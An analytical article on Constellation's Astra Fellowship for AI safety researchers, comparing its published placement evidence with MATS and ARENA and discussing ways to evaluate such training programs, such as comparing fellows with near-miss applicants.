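
Harry Mayne worked with Evans and told Constellation that this was a chance "to learn how to conduct great empirical research". He was already a capable researcher when he arrived. Gould, an Astra fellow at Redwood with a doctorate in string theory, lists Mayne as first author and himself as third on *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a 2026 study of self-explanations. They submitted it to ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference whose deadline fell in late January, so most of the work must have come before the fellowship, and the paper should not count as Astra's.

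Constellation also credits earlier fellows with research on capability elicitation, or getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do. It says that fellows have briefed "senior, international stakeholders" on AI verification, which is how countries or companies could check that others are keeping to an agreement about AI. It does not say who gave the briefings, who heard them or which cohort was involved. The fellows may have met these stakeholders through a separate Constellation program that brings senior decision-makers to Berkeley to learn about the risks of AI. It is impossible to tell whether the briefings mattered without knowing what the stakeholders did afterward.

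### Missing numbers and the next cohort

Constellation does not seem to have published how many fellows were in either 2026 cohort, how many people applied, or what jobs the January fellows found. It still relied on the 80 percent figure for 2024 when calling for applications to the fall cohort. That was reasonable in April, when many January fellows were still in the program, but even those who took the full extension had finished by July. Apart from Kwon's new job, the public evidence is mainly three testimonials, from Mayne, Yong Zheng-Xin and Andy Wang, which praise the experience but do not mention employment.

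The long list of mentors suggests that the fall cohort is larger than the 20 or so people planned for 2024, but this is weak evidence because some mentors may have taken no fellows and others several. Astra's acceptance rate is also unknown. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate of 3 to 10 percent for selective full-time programs, and about 1.6 percent for the Anthropic Fellows Program.

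There is also some confusion about a fourth cohort. On September 16, 2026, two days after the fall program began, *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) advertised a new five-month fellowship on a scholarship listings site. The notice was probably an old one with a new title, since its web address still refers to 2026 and the same site had run a notice for the January cohort exactly a year earlier (Opportunities for Youth, 2025). Constellation appears to have issued no call of its own for 2027, and in early November cleverhack found only a form for people who wanted to hear about future rounds.

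Constellation's leadership was changing at about the same time. By November 2026, Nicole Ross was its interim chief executive. She had previously run its events and coordination work and had worked at Coefficient Giving. Constellation has not said whether the change will affect Astra.

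## How the evidence compares with that of MATS and ARENA

In 2023, Astra and MATS recruited for the same winter, and a reader of Constellation's call for applications asked how to choose between them. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that MATS put more emphasis on preparing people to lead their own research and offered some of them a four-month extension. It also had staff to coach participants, a cohort of 50 to 60 people, and alumni who had founded organizations such as Apollo Research. Kidd thought Astra was "an obviously better choice" for people interested mainly in governance or a few other subjects that MATS did not cover that winter. A Constellation organizer thought the main differences were the advisors and the location, since Astra fellows would work alongside the researchers who used Constellation's office.

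The two programs have since become more alike. In 2026 MATS had tracks for policy and strategy and for technical governance, according to its admissions analysis (MATS, 2026). Its mentors that summer included people from METR and the AI Futures Project, both of which have close ties to Astra. Astra has added most of the support that Kidd described. Constellation now provides research managers, a team that helps fellows find jobs, and help with hiring and fundraising for those who start organizations. Some of the know-how may have come from MATS, because Aris Richardson and Henry Sleight, both on Constellation's staff, previously worked on MATS programs.

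### What the three programs publish

The table shows the latest information on Astra, MATS and ARENA.

| | Astra | MATS | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mentored research leading to work in AI safety | Mentored research to speed up entry into AI safety | Machine learning skills for safety research |
| Length | Five months | 12 weeks, with a possible funded extension of 6 to 12 months | Five weeks, the first of them optional |
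| Entry level | No AI safety experience required, though the strategy stream expects familiarity with the risks | Research, technical and soft skills, with final selection by mentors | Good programmers with some knowledge of AI safety |
| Latest cohort | Size unpublished | About 120 offers to 2,200 applicants, summer 2026 | 26 finishers from 571 applicants, May–June 2026 |
| Main outcome published | Over 80 percent of the first cohort in full-time safety jobs | About 80 percent of alumni in AI safety or security | Gains in self-rated skill, plus job plans |

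The placement rates of Astra and MATS look almost identical, but Constellation's claim is about a single cohort of perhaps 20 people, while MATS's is about a program that had trained 446 fellows by 2026. Around 10 percent of those MATS fellows had cofounded an AI safety startup. Neither organization defines which work counts when stating its rate.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts and found 78 percent of respondents working on alignment, with 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent doing research independently. Constellation's claim is about full-time "roles". If that excludes independent researchers, the comparable MATS figure is at most 49 percent. If it includes them, the two programs did about equally well.

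The MATS report also gives its response rate, 46 percent, so readers can calculate how far off the headline figure could be, which they can't do for Astra. Of about 157 alumni, 72 responded, and about 56 of those respondents were working on alignment. If none of the 85 who didn't respond were, the true share would be 36 percent, and if all of them were, it would be 90 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field probably answer its surveys less often.

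A newer survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that it is "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and should be used only as an upper bound. It may not be reliable even for that, because it puts 94 percent of respondents in the most recent group at AI safety organizations and 100 percent at frontier labs, which is possible only if the categories overlap almost completely. The survey is more useful for understanding how MATS helped. Thirty-two people credited better skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit therefore came from making participants easier for employers to find and trust.

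Christopher Clay assembled a larger dataset that does not depend on survey responses. He examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, including MATS but not Astra, and estimated that about 80 percent stayed in AI safety. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted, and calls such results directional. Still, if 80 percent is typical of selective fellowships, Astra's figure is not evidence that it does better than the others.

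Clay also found that 21.5 percent of the fellows had done at least one other fellowship. About 11 percent did another one afterward, but only 7 percent of MATS fellows did. Astra now hopes to recruit MATS alumni, so this overlap will probably grow there.

### Why ARENA needs a different measure

ARENA reports on four aims: finding good participants, teaching them, connecting them with the field and speeding up their careers. At the end of its eighth round, six of the 26 participants (23 percent) had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but ARENA notes that all six had their offers before the program began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA or in the London office that hosts it.

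By contrast, none of the 29 participants in the seventh round reported a newly confirmed full-time job on the last day, according to ARENA, although four were in hiring processes and another 24 were applying or planning to. Yet they rated the program 9.7 out of 10, while participants in the eighth round rated it 8.8. Ranked by placement rate, the eighth round would come well above the seventh because of jobs that ARENA did nothing to create.

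Over the five weeks of teaching in the eighth round, participants' average rating of their own ability rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 in mechanistic interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluating language models. They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. One participant thought the time saved mattered less than the "structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

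These are weak measures, because people who have just enjoyed a course tend to think they learned a lot. ARENA asked participants whether they had misjudged their skills at the start, and most thought they had not, but that is also a self-assessment. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and a similar test of the course material, before and after, would show more than any survey. ARENA could also check later whether participants went on to programs such as MATS or Astra. For someone at that stage, another fellowship may be the right result, though it would count as a failure if only jobs were counted as successes.

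### The 2026 audit

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the public evidence on 17 training programs, including Astra, MATS and ARENA. None had published a comparison group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two put caveats beside their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own beliefs.

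Like all the other programs, Astra has no comparison group and no measures fixed in advance. Lacking a comparison group is normal for the field, but Constellation also does not appear to have published a response rate, a full cost or caveats to the 80 percent figure. On this evidence, Astra is less open than MATS and ARENA, which publish reports that include their limitations.

Thomas-Walters also thought that the better-funded programs tended to be less rigorous. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd replied that the camp probably did so because it had trouble raising money, while richer programs had less reason to. His explanation doesn't make the pattern more reassuring, since it suggests that funders have not demanded public evidence.

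### Two questions behind a placement rate

A placement rate doesn't show whether the fellow would have found such a job anyway, or whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if neither would have happened.

A placement rate doesn't measure how many workers a program adds to the field. As a hypothetical example, suppose 16 of 20 Astra fellows go into AI safety, a placement rate of 80 percent, but 12 of them would have done so without the program. Astra has then added four candidates to the field. If employers would have filled two of those four jobs equally well with other people, the field has gained two workers.

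MATS has asked its alumni about the first question, but the results are hard to interpret. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is too weak an answer to combine with "probably". Thirty percent also said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this as a sign that MATS selects people motivated enough to enter the field anyway. It could equally mean that they expected a great deal from the mentoring, since a newcomer needs more than motivation to get a supervisor or a reference.

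None of the 17 programs has published anything on the second question, which only employers can answer. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without this candidate. METR could probably have answered in a few minutes for Michael Chen, who joined straight after Astra.

### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

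To answer the first question, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so later differences between them would mostly reflect the program.

The researchers would first choose an outcome, for which Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure. They would then use the program's applicant scores to identify people on both sides of the cutoff, and check LinkedIn and conference proceedings to see what those people were doing. This requires no survey or change to a current cohort, though the program would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. Two further safeguards came out of the discussion of the proposal: publishing the analysis plan in advance, and having someone who does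 not know which applicants were admitted classify the outcomes.

With enough applicants, researchers could use a regression discontinuity design. They would plot the share of applicants working in AI safety against application score and estimate the size of any jump at the admission cutoff. A jump would be evidence that admission itself made a difference, because differences in applicants' ability would produce a smooth rise.

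This works only if luck largely decides who falls just above or just below the cutoff. MATS has evidence that it does. In three cohorts, application information explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Coding test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. This may be partly because mentors rated only applicants good enough to get in, which makes any test look less accurate.

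One Astra cohort is far too small for such a study. Suppose 80 percent of fellows and 60 percent of near-miss applicants end up in AI safety, which would be a large effect. With 20 people in each group, 16 fellows and 12 near-miss applicants would be in the field, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to +48 percentage points. The study would have about a 28 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need about 82 people in each group, or about four cohorts of 20, to have an 80 percent chance. If the near-miss figure were 70 percent, making the difference 10 points, it would need about 290 in each group, or almost 15 cohorts. A regression discontinuity would need even more people, because it relies mainly on those closest to the cutoff.

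Thomas-Walters therefore wants to pool results across programs. This would give a usable average for the field but reveal little about Astra itself. MATS could come close to running a useful study alone, since in summer 2026 it made 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. A small study that found no difference would not show that the program had no effect.

Comparing Astra's fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place has two further difficulties. Mentors help choose the fellows, and in the strategy stream they set their own tests, so there may be no single score or cutoff. Some people who narrowly miss Astra will also go to MATS or a company fellowship instead, and a comparison with them would measure how much better Astra is than the next program. That is useful to a funder choosing between the two, but it could make both look ineffective.

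Enough time has passed to assess the first cohort, whose 18 months ended in mid-2025. The January 2026 cohort received its offers in November 2025, so its 18 months end in May 2027.

### Replies to the proposal

Kidd replied that MATS aims mainly to get strong people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would eventually have got there without it. This is a reasonable aim if the next few years matter most. Thomas-Walters answered that this aim makes the study easier, because researchers can compare how long fellows and near-miss applicants took to find a first job. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

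Kidd objected more strongly to another commenter's suggestion to admit some applicants at random. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and they are harder to find than good applicants. Weaker fellows could waste the mentors' time in years when, in Kidd's view, every cohort matters. These are good reasons not to randomize, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, a study of past applicants would not affect mentor assignments or weaken a cohort.

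Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and had probably done the same for its other large grantees. Those could include Constellation, so the main funder may have evidence that isn't public. But one commenter objected that deciding where to spend money is a different job from measuring a program's effect, and applicants and other donors cannot check unpublished work. Kidd agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better, but thought such a team would need rare expertise in AI safety strategy.

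Other critics pointed out that a few people may account for most of a program's value. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said the organization ran them mostly for the best three participants in a group of about 15. A comparison at the cutoff would never include those three. Thomas-Walters conceded that the method measures the effect only on people near the cutoff, which helps a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places or 60 but not whether the program should exist. Thomas-Walters added that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

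That answer works better for jobs than for collaborations. Even if Eli Lifland would have found work in AI safety without Astra, he might not have drafted a scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo. A study of employment at 18 months would record the same result whether or not they had worked together.

Programs also do some of the screening for employers, as Astra did when METR could see Chen's work before hiring. This helps the employer even when the candidate would have found a similar job elsewhere. Thomas-Walters accepted this as a benefit and proposed asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. Screening may be one of Astra's main benefits, because many of its mentors work for possible employers.

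### Which people does the field lack?

Whether an employer could have hired someone equally good depends on which people are scarce. In a spring 2026 review of hiring needs, Weronika Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from AI safety research programs that year. She thought there was a greater shortage of senior researchers, research managers, experienced operations staff and grantmakers, of whom perhaps 30 to 60 worked on AI safety worldwide. MATS reached a similar view of research hiring from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organizations hired very selectively because they had too few senior people to supervise juniors, and that AI was raising the bar further by automating some of the work.

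If junior researchers are plentiful, many placements may only change which of them gets the job. But employers may not want to hire many of the people who apply, so a fellow who can work with little supervision may be hard to replace even when there are hundreds of applicants. Thomas-Walters suggests testing this with data on how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and why searches fail. Nobody seems to have published such data for AI safety.

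Żurek had a personal reason to value programs for people other than researchers, as she was herself an Astra fellow on a track for "fieldbuilding" (recruiting, training and connecting people in the field). She had been in AI safety for four months when she published the review, and she could not imagine becoming a fieldbuilder from outside without a similar opportunity. This is only one fellow's opinion, but it concerns a role with few other ways in.

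Astra's strategy and governance stream meets some of the need she describes. It seeks mid-career professionals, and it could well produce grantmakers because so many of its mentors come from Coefficient Giving. It does less for operations and management, since most of its fellows work on their mentors' research priorities and the fall cohort has no separate fieldbuilding stream. It also takes up the time of senior people, whom the field lacks most.

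That time is well spent if fellows later become mentors themselves. Three members of the first cohort were mentoring for Astra in 2026, little more than two years after they finished. If the cohort had 20 people, that is 15 percent of it. Some of them might have become mentors anyway, but because the field is short of supervisors, this figure is a better measure of Astra's usefulness than the share of fellows who found jobs.
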